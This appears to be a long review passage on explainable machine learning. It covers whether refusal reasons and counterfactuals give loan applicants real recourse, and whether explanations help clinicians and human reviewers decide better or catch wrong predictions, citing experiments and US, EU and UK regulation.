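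The reasons given for a refusal were also a poor guide to what the applicant should change to be approved. For about a third of applicants, the four features that a company gave as reasons did not overlap with the features it said to change. Two companies' suggestions for the same applicant had nothing in common even more often, in 62 to 88 per cent of cases depending on the model.

These acceptance rates are probably too low for applicants who were only narrowly refused. The sample included applicants far above the 10 per cent threshold, and the models were less refined than those lenders use. The credit bureau had hidden the names of some features from the companies, so nobody tested how well the tools' output translates into reason codes, which are all that an applicant normally sees.

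### Recourse

Researchers use the word recourse for an applicant's ability to get a different decision from the same model. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define it as an optimisation problem. For a person with features x, find the action a that solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

where +1 means approval and A(x) is the set of changes that this person could actually make. She can't get younger or give back a doctorate, and she can't own half a credit card. If the problem has a solution, it is her cheapest route to approval. If it has none, she has no recourse.

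This differs from the counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues mainly in the set A(x). Their search can return a change of race, and it can miss a useful change when one exists. For linear models, the method of Ustun and colleagues either finds the easiest action or proves that there isn't one, usually in under a tenth of a second. They suggest sending applicants a list of such actions. In their example, a refused applicant would be approved if she cut her credit cards from five to three, reduced her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opened both a savings account and a retirement account.

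In the loan model, the applicant's recourse is to clear her debt. If the lender refused everyone with a risk of 25 or more, clearing the debt would not be enough, because her risk would still be 30. She would have no recourse until her late payment stopped counting as recent. A stricter threshold can therefore remove recourse without any change to the model.

A linear model that uses only features people can change gives everyone recourse, provided it doesn't refuse everybody. A single feature that people can't change can break this guarantee, even if the model is accurate. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives an invented example in which the two features are being 60 or over and having at least $60,000 in savings. Among older people with such savings, 10 repaid and 30 did not, so the most accurate model refuses them. It also refuses older people with smaller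 savings, so an older applicant can't get approved by saving more.

### Reasons that lead nowhere

To find out how common this is, Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and tested the changes each refused applicant could make. With a logistic regression on FICO's home-equity data, 41 per cent of refused applicants could have gained approval by changing one feature, and 37 per cent would have had to change two or more together. The other 22 per cent had no recourse. With a boosted tree model (XGBoost) on the same data, 53 per cent had no recourse.

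They then listed each applicant's top four features, as a lender might in a notice. For the logistic regression, 77 per cent of the SHAP lists and 93 per cent of the LIME lists contained no feature that would have reversed the decision on its own. These figures somewhat understate how well the methods did, because 59 per cent of applicants had no single change that would have reversed the decision. Among the other 41 per cent, SHAP listed at least one feature that would have worked for a little over half, and LIME did so for fewer than one in five. Leaving out features that nobody can change lowered SHAP's 77 per cent only slightly, to 70.

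Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead. For feature j, this is the share of the possible changes to that feature, Aⱼ(x), that lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would accept her with two loans or none but refuse her with one, so her number of loans scores 2/3 because two of the three possible changes would get her accepted. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Her age scores 0. The score treats every possible change as equally likely, which is a rough assumption, since someone with three loans is more likely to pay off one than all of them.

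The gap at one loan came from an invented example, but similar problems appear in a model trained on a Kaggle dataset of about 120,000 borrowers. One applicant, who was using 99 per cent of her available credit, would have been approved if she had cut this to 66 per cent, but not if she had cut it to 55 per cent. For another, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have secured the loan was a drop of at least $581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, that a lower income is better. A lender can prevent this by constraining the model during training so that a higher income never counts against an applicant. Without such a constraint, a notice that lists "income" could lead an applicant to seek a higher income when the model favours a lower one.

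Responsiveness scores would be useful alongside the reasons in a refusal notice, but they would be a poor replacement for them. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people with no recourse, because any list of features would mislead them. US lenders can't do that, since they must give the principal reasons whether or not the applicant can change them. Withholding explanations could also make it harder to challenge a decision, because an applicant refused for something she can't change may need to know what it was. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations limited to easy changes could hide a decision that depended mostly on race, and leave the applicant believing that she had control over the outcome.

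### Changing one feature changes others

All these calculations change the listed features and hold everything else still, which people can rarely do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show what this can cost an applicant. A lender approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

and an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The usual counterfactuals would tell her to raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30 per cent of their salary. If her salary rises to $85,000, her balance will grow by $3,000 to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly $225,000. She needs a rise of $10,000, and the counterfactual asked for $25,000.

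Acting on a reason can also have side effects that hurt the applicant. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant to increase his income, so he moves to a better-paid job. His length of employment, which the model also uses, drops to zero, and the lender refuses him again. He may not have known that length of employment mattered, because a short list of reasons doesn't include the things he should keep unchanged. Blattner and Spiess mention an applicant who pays down her credit cards with a personal loan, so her score improves much less than the model's response to lower card balances would suggest.

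Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the features in a counterfactual is certain to bring approval only if those features don't affect any others in the causal model. They instead search over actions. For each possible action, they use the causal model to work out how the applicant's other features would change, then choose the one that takes the least effort among those that would lead the lender to approve her. This is the right calculation for an applicant who wants to know what to do. But it needs a full set of equations for how salary, savings, debt and other features affect one another, with no hidden common causes, and a lender's records don't contain that. Simple links can still be included. Cheon and colleagues, for example, build in the rule that a person gets older as her account history gets longer.

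### What the lender does not know about the applicant

To pick the easiest change, a lender has to compare a pay rise with an extra year in the same job. The usual methods base this comparison on the data. Ustun and colleagues, for instance, measure the difficulty of a change by how far it moves a person up or down a ranking of the population. Barocas and colleagues object that such a scale doesn't measure effort. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders would give the same applicant different advice. A change that is easy for one person may also be impossible for someone looking after a sick parent.

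The applicant also has aims that have nothing to do with the loan. Advice to stay in her job is bad if she was about to leave it for one with better health insurance. She may also want credit only at a low interest rate, while the counterfactual describes what she would need to get a loan at a high one. A lender free to choose which rate to explain could choose the most profitable one.

A lender could tailor its advice to an applicant by finding out about her health, family and plans, but few applicants would want to give a bank that information just to get a more useful refusal letter. Offering several options and letting her choose seems better, because she knows how hard each would be for her and the lender doesn't have to ask.

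### Advice that expires

Lenders retrain their models regularly, so an applicant may do everything the lender suggested and then face a different model. This matters most for slow changes, such as saving $10,000 over two years, which are often the important ones. Wachter and colleagues therefore argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise to lend to the applicant if she makes the changes, even if the lender has since retrained its model.

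As the previous section showed, the law doesn't require this. A permanent promise could be expensive for lenders, who may need to retrain a model because a recession has made the old one too generous. A promise with an expiry date, like a mortgage offer, would cost less and still give the applicant something to plan around. Without any promise, the advice is reliable only for changes she can make quickly.

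### Explanation cards

An applicant could plan better if she knew how much room for error she had. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in October 2026 are meant to show this. The applicant who planned to raise her balance to $14,000 relied on two assumptions, which they call monotonicity and stability. Monotonicity means that a higher balance would also be enough. Stability means that the advice would still hold if her other features, such as her age, changed a little in the meantime. She can't test these assumptions on the model, but the provider of the explanation can, and can then print the results on the card.

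Their sample card uses a decision tree trained on old credit records from southern Germany, with amounts in Deutschmarks. The lender tells the applicant that it refused her because she has no savings, and that she should open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. It then sets out the limits of this advice:

- Any amount above 100 marks will also do, as long as she doesn't open a checking account.
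- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- A change in her job or in the number of people who depend on her could alter the decision.
- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and savings below 100 marks, get the same refusal and the same advice.

The condition about the checking account shows why the card is useful. Someone who goes to a bank to open a savings account might easily open a checking account on the same visit, and the plain counterfactual includes no warning about that.

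These limits are easy to find in a decision tree. Each path ends in a group defined by cut-offs on certain features, and everyone in the group gets the same decision, so the card can list those cut-offs. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a stable region around it is informative in the sense of their earlier theorem, even when the model could be any continuous function. They don't show how to find such a region for a neural network, which has no cut-offs to copy. The region may also be too small for anyone to aim for, in which case the card only warns the applicant that the advice is fragile. The card describes the current model, so retraining can make it outdated, as with any other advice.

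Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so it isn't known whether applicants would understand the cards. They cite a 2024 experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues in which lay people found counterfactuals that described a region easier to understand than ones that described a single point. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people who understand an explanation go on to get a loan. Blattner and Spiess, and Cheon and colleagues, worked entirely from records, so their results show what would happen if people made certain changes, not what people do after reading a notice.

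### Would useful reasons help people game the score?

According to Barocas and colleagues, short lists of reasons appeal to businesses partly because they reveal too little for applicants to game the model, that is, to change a feature without becoming more likely to repay. The German card would make gaming easy, because an applicant could borrow 100 marks from a friend, deposit the money, and return it once she had the loan.

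Clearing a large debt is much harder to fake, and someone who has done it has more money left each month for repayments. So the objection applies mainly to features that are merely signs of a reliable borrower, rather than those that affect whether a person can repay. Barocas and colleagues conclude that the only sure protection is to build the model from features that directly affect repayment. Lenders can also protect themselves by using features that nobody can change, as Ustun and colleagues note, but these features leave some people without recourse.

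When a lender keeps its reasons secret, an applicant who would pay off a debt to get approved doesn't know which one to pay off, and the lender loses a good customer. But if too many applicants game a feature that the lender discloses, it will stop predicting repayment and the lender will drop it when it next retrains the model. That hurts applicants who were still following the advice honestly.

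Barocas and colleagues also warn that outsiders could eventually reconstruct the model if lenders offer many counterfactuals or a tool for trying out changes. This risk justifies limiting how many questions one person can ask, but hardly justifies refusing an applicant three or four options. Lenders could also measure gaming by checking whether people accepted after acting on a notice repay as well as other borrowers with the same score.

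## Do clinicians decide better when the model's prediction is explained?

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make when they see a prediction and its explanation with those they make when they see only the prediction. If the comparison is with unaided decisions, the prediction alone may account for the whole difference. In experiments that separate the two effects, accurate predictions usually improve decisions, and explanations then add little on average. Wrong predictions make decisions worse, and explanations have not reliably prevented this.

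### An accurate model and a biased one

The largest of these experiments tested good and bad predictions on the same clinicians. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and published their results in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Each clinician reviewed nine online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether each patient had each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways.

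According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, the clinicians judged two patients without help, six with a model's prediction and one with advice from a fictional colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap of the X-ray with each prediction and the other 231 to see only the prediction.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers deliberately biased. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density in these older patients.

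The clinicians got 73 per cent of the judgments right when working alone. The table shows how much their accuracy changed from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 | 1.5 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 | 2.2 |

Out of 100 judgments, clinicians got about 76 right with the accurate model's predictions and 77 when they also saw heatmaps. With a biased model, they got about 62 right, or 64 with heatmaps. The biased predictions lowered accuracy about five times as much as the heatmaps then raised it. Most of the drop came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

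Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice these heatmaps and stop relying on the model, because the fault was meant to be obvious. One likely reason they didn't is that people would see a bright patch over bone as a warning only if they knew that models take such shortcuts. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 per cent of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased. Her team also suggested that clinicians might need training with heatmaps, or that a description in words might work better.

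The participants were younger than average and answering a web survey, so the exact figures may not apply on a hospital ward. But because participants were randomly assigned to see the heatmaps or not, this experiment gives better evidence about the effect of explanations than most later ones.

### From the bare prediction to the explained one

In a more common design, the same clinicians decide first alone, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation. Four experiments of this kind used quite different explanations.

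In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their system named the signs it had detected, such as white lines or black dots at the edge, and outlined each one on the photograph. An ordinary heatmap highlights areas of the image without naming what the system found there.

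In the study of dating pregnancies from ultrasound images, Nicolson and colleagues used a model that estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of its image with prototypes, which are parts of images from the training data. The screen showed the clinician the matches, such as a part of the head that looked like part of a 30-week fetus. The explanation came from the model's own calculation, so a poor result can't be blamed on a post-hoc approximation, although the four prototypes on the screen left out about a fifth of the calculation.

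In the third experiment, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, which average the saliency maps of many slightly altered copies of an image to remove noise. The experiment appears in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026).

The fourth study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), concerned treatment. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, and the researchers measured how far each dose was from one set by three specialists. The explanation listed the features behind the model's recommended dose and, where two features acted together, their joint effect.

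| Task | Measure | Alone | With prediction | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain tumours | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Dating pregnancies | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin | Average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles.)

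Adding an explanation to the prediction did not bring a statistically significant further improvement in any of the four studies. In the first three, most of the improvement came from the prediction alone. In the insulin study, neither adding the prediction nor adding the explanation had a significant effect by itself, but the two together did.

All four extra gains are in the same direction, which is mild evidence that explanations help a little. However, the explained round always came third and last, when the clinicians were seeing the same cases again, so any improvement from practice would be counted as a benefit of the explanation. Breaks of at least a day in the pregnancy study and at least a week in the insulin study would have reduced the effect of practice but not removed it.

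Small samples also make estimates imprecise. Nicolson and colleagues had ten participants, nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician, and published how much each one's error changed when the explanations were added. Error fell by 1.4 days on average, but ten results this scattered are compatible with a true average effect anywhere from a fall of about 4.5 days to a rise of about 1.7. The study therefore didn't detect a benefit, but it can't show that explanations are useless.

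Explanations can also make many decisions worse even when they produce a small net gain. In the neurosurgeon study, 31 per cent of the decisions that people changed because of the explanation got worse. In the melanoma study, 52 clinicians became more accurate with explanations, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same.

### Who gains and who loses

The effect of explanations varied widely between participants in the pregnancy study. Two sonographers cut their average error by 7.1 days when explanations were added, while another participant's error grew by 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most said the explanations had shown which part of the image the model was using. Another participant found that the matching regions often had nothing to do with the image being assessed. A third didn't want explanations, saying that proof of the model's accuracy would be "as much explanation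 as I need".

Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from explanations. Participants who said after the last round that the explanations had helped them did tend to perform better (a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error). Encouragingly, this suggests that clinicians can tell when an explanation is useful to them, but a hospital would find out which clinicians benefit only after installing the system.

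Part of the trouble may have been that both the task and the explanations were unfamiliar. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus and looking up a growth chart, and nobody trains them to judge gestational age by eye. The explanations were based on visual resemblance, and none of the ten had used heatmaps to analyse images before.

Two studies suggest that less experienced clinicians benefit most from explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians written diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, with or without marks on the image showing where the disease was. The marks raised the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians by a statistically significant 5.66 per cent. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.41 per cent, which was not significant. In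 the insulin study, clinicians with one to three years' experience improved significantly with the full system, while those with more experience hardly changed.

The X-ray result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The gains of 5.66 and 3.41 per cent are not far apart, and the fact that only one was statistically significant does not show that the groups differ. The melanoma study found the opposite pattern, with clinicians more experienced in dermoscopy (examining skin through a lighted magnifier) gaining slightly more from the explanations. Accuracy fell most in the group that rarely used the technique. Perhaps a mark that shows where to look helps beginners, while a list of technical signs helps only clinicians who can check them, but no experiment has tested this directly.

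### Wrong advice and faulty explanations

Every piece of advice in the study by Gaube and colleagues was correct, so the marks on the X-rays could hardly do harm. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) included wrong advice in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The clinicians made five choices without a recommendation and twelve with one that they believed came from a model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong.

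The recommendations came with one of four things:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction
- rules of thumb from specialists, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep

Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated each antidepressant for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). Clinicians deciding alone scored 0.357 on average.

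| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

With correct advice, no kind of explanation made a significant difference. Wrong advice lowered the scores, and none of the explanations clearly prevented this. With wrong advice, the facts from the patient's history gave the lowest score, the only one of the four significantly below the score for deciding alone. However, Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference between that score (0.262) and the score for wrong advice without an explanation (0.298). The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations made decisions worse, although Nicolson and colleagues cite it as a case of this.

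The clinicians also gained surprisingly little from the good advice. Always taking the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, but clinicians with advice averaged 0.356, practically the same as without it. An explanation can't do much for people who have already decided to ignore the recommendation. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it.

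Other results on wrong predictions are inconclusive. Chanda and colleagues found that when the melanoma system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it in 63 per cent of cases without explanations and 67.9 per cent with them, but the increase could be due to chance. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians using the biased models were slightly more accurate with heatmaps than without.

He and colleagues tested what happens when the explanation is wrong. For ten patients, they kept the model's recommended dose but, without warning the clinicians, shuffled the features and their contributions in the explanation so that the reasons no longer made medical sense. The benefit of the explained system shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were affected most.

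This is the most direct evidence that clinicians take in the content of an explanation rather than just feeling reassured by having one. But the evidence is thin, with only eight clinicians and ten cases. The "benefit" score also combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so part of the loss may have come from clinicians rightly becoming less confident after reading nonsensical explanations.

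The correct explanations in this study may also have misrepresented the model. The researchers started with a method related to Shapley values, then added constraints so that the explanations would agree with medical knowledge, such as that a rise in blood glucose should count towards a higher dose. Specialists' agreement with the ten main reasons rose from 58.6 to 80.6 per cent. But the constraints changed the explanations and not the model, so they may have made the explanations less faithful as well as more plausible. If the model had treated a rise in glucose as a reason for a lower dose, the constrained explanation would tend to hide this. The explanations could still have helped junior clinicians by reminding them what to consider when setting a dose, though a page from a textbook might have done that just as well.

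### Heatmaps, similar cases and medical concepts

Ud Din and colleagues think another kind of explanation might do better than heatmaps, which have done poorly. Of the 51 imaging studies in their review, 37 tested attribution methods, mostly heatmaps. Clinicians tended to like these, but the better studies seldom found that they improved diagnosis. In one, 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancers with increasingly detailed explanations, and they were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the system.

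The review reports more consistent success for explanations by example, such as similar past cases and counterfactual images, and for explanations that use medical concepts, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. In a study with 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent when they saw similar cases. The review's strongest evidence for counterfactual images is a randomised experiment in which 118 people understood them better, trusted them more and found them more satisfying than LIME or another attribution method. But these people were not medical experts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how doctors would use such images.

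The largest study of concept-based explanations involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals and used fetal ultrasound scans. The explanations pointed to anatomical landmarks and image quality, and the clinicians judged them useful in 75 per cent of cases. That figure measures the clinicians' opinion of the explanations rather than the effect on their decisions, and clinicians have often rated heatmaps well too.

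Two other results should lower expectations for examples. The prototypes in the pregnancy study, which were a kind of example, produced no significant gain. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants saw a model's diagnosis with one of three kinds of support: figures on the model's performance, the contribution of each feature, or examples. The participants' sensitivity, the share of infected patients they detected, was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups. With a standard clinical rule instead of the model, it was 0.10. The model's diagnosis presumably accounted for most of this improvement, since sensitivity hardly differed between the three kinds of support.

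Systems can also explain their predictions in sentences, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tests several formats for such explanations in radiology.

### Twenty-three positive studies out of 34

A simple count of studies suggests that explanations help. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 34 studies explicitly measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported a positive effect, six mixed effects, four no effect and one a negative effect.

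But counting positive studies doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The neurosurgeon study counts as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent. Accuracy rose 5.2 points with the prediction alone, and the further 0.8 points with the explanation could be chance. Any study that compares an explained prediction with no help at all can count as positive even if the explanation adds nothing.

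In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, twenty physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP values. Their accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65. The physicians never saw the prediction without the SHAP values, so it is unclear whether the SHAP values contributed to the improvement.

The review rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because it automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk. The median number of clinicians was ten. The review describes what happened to clinicians' diagnoses in three of the eight studies. The neurosurgeons did not improve significantly with explanations, the clinicians assessing breast cancers did worse with more detailed ones, and emergency physicians using a system with heatmaps did not change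 their diagnoses.

The review also leaves out several relevant experiments, including Jabbour et al., Chanda et al. and Nicolson et al. The Jabbour experiment alone had 457 participants, compared with 861 across all the studies the review covers. Adding these three would make the case for explanations look weaker, since none found a clear gain from the explanation itself.

### Why the results conflict

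Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how accurate the advice was. Suppose an explanation makes a doctor follow the model more often, whether or not the model is right. In the invented X-ray case from the start, the model is right on 90 films out of 100 and the doctor on 85. On 12 films the model is right and she is wrong, and on 7 she is right and the model is wrong. If the explanation leads her to switch to the model's answer on half of each group, she gains 6 correct answers and loses 3.5, which raises her score from 85 to 87.5.

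Now suppose that a weaker model is right on only 80 films, and that both it and she are wrong on 5. Then only the model is right on 10 films, and only she is right on 15. The explanation affects her behaviour exactly as before, but it now gains her 5 correct answers and loses her 7.5, so her score falls by 2.5. In an experiment where the advice is always correct, like that of Gaube and colleagues, there are no such losses, so the result is almost certain to favour explanations. Experiments with many wrong predictions will tend to find that explanations do harm.

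The opposite bias is also possible. If clinicians are already very accurate without help, or the prediction alone corrects most of their mistakes, even a good explanation can improve their decisions only slightly.

The choice of what to measure matters as much. In the melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by about 12 per cent and their trust in the system by about 18 per cent, but barely changed their accuracy. Measuring only confidence and trust would have made the explanations look like a clear success. Nicolson and colleagues found a slight rise in confidence and a fall in trust that was not significant. Explanations did not significantly increase participants' reliance on the model. That reliance was appropriate in 69.2 per cent of cases with explanations and 65.8 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. By the end of the study,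 participants were less comfortable with the idea of using such a model in their own practice than at the start.

People's reports of their own understanding are also unreliable. The review describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of output from an AI system and often overestimated how much they had understood.

Clinicians' trust in a model is worth studying, but they can trust a model without benefiting from it. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model on made-up patient records. The psychologists liked seeing which features counted for and against each prediction, because this resembled their own reasoning. They would trust the model for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview, and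 they wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed. The interviews can't show whether the psychologists would have chosen better treatments with the model.

Finally, almost all the experiments used written cases on a screen rather than real patients. Participants in a web survey can't harm anyone or order another test, and they may agree with a model that they would question on the ward. They also have little to distract them from the explanation, whereas a busy doctor might never open it. These differences could make the effect of an explanation look larger or smaller than it would be in practice.

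### Trials in real care

Ud Din and colleagues searched the literature up to 17 November 2025 and found no randomised trial of explanations in the clinical use of medical imaging. Only four of the 51 studies they reviewed took place in or close to normal care, and the two that most directly tested diagnosis had different results. One, at three centres, reported that clinicians became significantly better at grading narrowed carotid arteries from ultrasound videos. In the other, in 2020, 45 physicians in an emergency department used a model with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They took no more notice of the prediction than of the heatmap, so the study can't show whether a different explanation would have persuaded them.

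Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai started using the insulin model and its explanations in December 2022, without waiting for trials. Doctors there can click on a recommended dose to see the ten main reasons for it. But He et al. tested the explanations on past records, by comparing the clinicians' doses with those of specialists, so the test could not show whether patients did better. None of the imaging studies in the review measured that either. A hospital could find out by showing some doctors the recommended dose with its explanation and others only the dose, and then comparing their patients' blood glucose.

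## When does an explanation help a human reviewer catch a wrong prediction?

An explanation helps a reviewer catch a wrong prediction when it lets her check the answer with less work than redoing the whole task. Many explanations don't do this, and she may then take them as a sign that the model is reliable. That may be why explanations did so little to protect clinicians from wrong advice.

### What a reviewer needs

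A reviewer who has the same information as the model but is less accurate at interpreting it can correct the model only if she gets information it lacks or has a way to check its answer. For example, a loan officer may know that the applicant's late payment was the bank's own mistake, and a doctor can examine the patient. The reviewer also needs time to look, the skill to understand what she finds, and the authority to overrule the model.

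Skill alone gives reviewers limited protection against wrong predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced radiologists, and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced.

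Officials increasingly accept that adding a human reviewer is not enough. In September 2026, a UK parliamentary committee concluded that the "mere presence" of a human reviewer does not make human involvement meaningful (Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, not simply one shaped by the system. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government, adds that reviewers also need the practical power to act on that view in the time they have.

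The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits and interpret its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A loan officer with four minutes for each file can be aware of automation bias and still have no time to counter it.

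The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to asking whether the reviewer can check the answer. It exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. An article in the National Law Review notes that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. Urgency matters because a doctor with two minutes can't review much, however good the explanation is. But the condition concerns what the software is intended to do, so a developer could presumably meet it without measuring how many errors doctors catch. The exemption also doesn't cover software that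 analyses medical images, so the chest X-ray model would remain a regulated device whatever explanation came with it.

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence" following an executive order (OCC, 2026). The framework covers two kinds of oversight, in which a person either approves each output before the bank uses it or monitors the system and can step in (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system does, according to the National Law Review. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a high volume of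 approvals can undermine oversight. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports a warning that just clicking "approve", or "a nominal click" in the OCC's words (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework*, 2026), doesn't count as real oversight.

The framework creates no new duties for banks and is mainly about generative AI and autonomous agents, while the principles in the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) apply to an ordinary credit-scoring model. The framework's risk ratings do take account of explainability, which Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes as whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. A rationale can pass that test without helping the loan officer spot a wrong score.

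### The cost of checking

Suppose a loan officer needs 20 minutes to assess a file from scratch, and the model is wrong on one file in ten. Redoing every file would take her 200 minutes per model error, and most people would eventually start to trust the model instead. Now suppose the explanation is "recent late payment, March 2026", and she can look up that payment in two minutes. Checking every file this way would take 20 minutes per model error, so she might actually do it. However, she will catch only the errors that show up in the payment record, and she still can't tell whether the model gives late payments too much weight.

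A heatmap on a chest X-ray saves much less work. If it highlights the lower right lung, the doctor still has to read that part of the film to see whether there is pneumonia. She also has to read the rest in case the model missed something.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The explanation was a path drawn through the maze to the exit that the AI had chosen, and it went through a wall if the AI was wrong. The explanation reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, because following a drawn path takes much less effort than finding one, but not in easy mazes, since people could easily solve those themselves. Explanations that were harder to read helped less. People also relied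 on wrong answers less when the researchers paid them more for getting the maze right.

The experiments are good evidence that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain, rather than ignoring explanations because of a fixed mental weakness. But a maze is close to the ideal case, because anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong. Most mistaken credit scores contain no error that is so easy to see. The model may have read every record correctly but combined them badly, or the applicant may turn out differently from others like her.

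Fok and Weld (2023) make the same distinction in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations help people do better than either the person or the model alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer, and that most explanations describe the model's reasoning without making this possible. For example, a list of SHAP values could show exactly how the model calculated a wrong score, and the officer would still be unable to tell from the list that the score was wrong.

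### When an explanation only persuades

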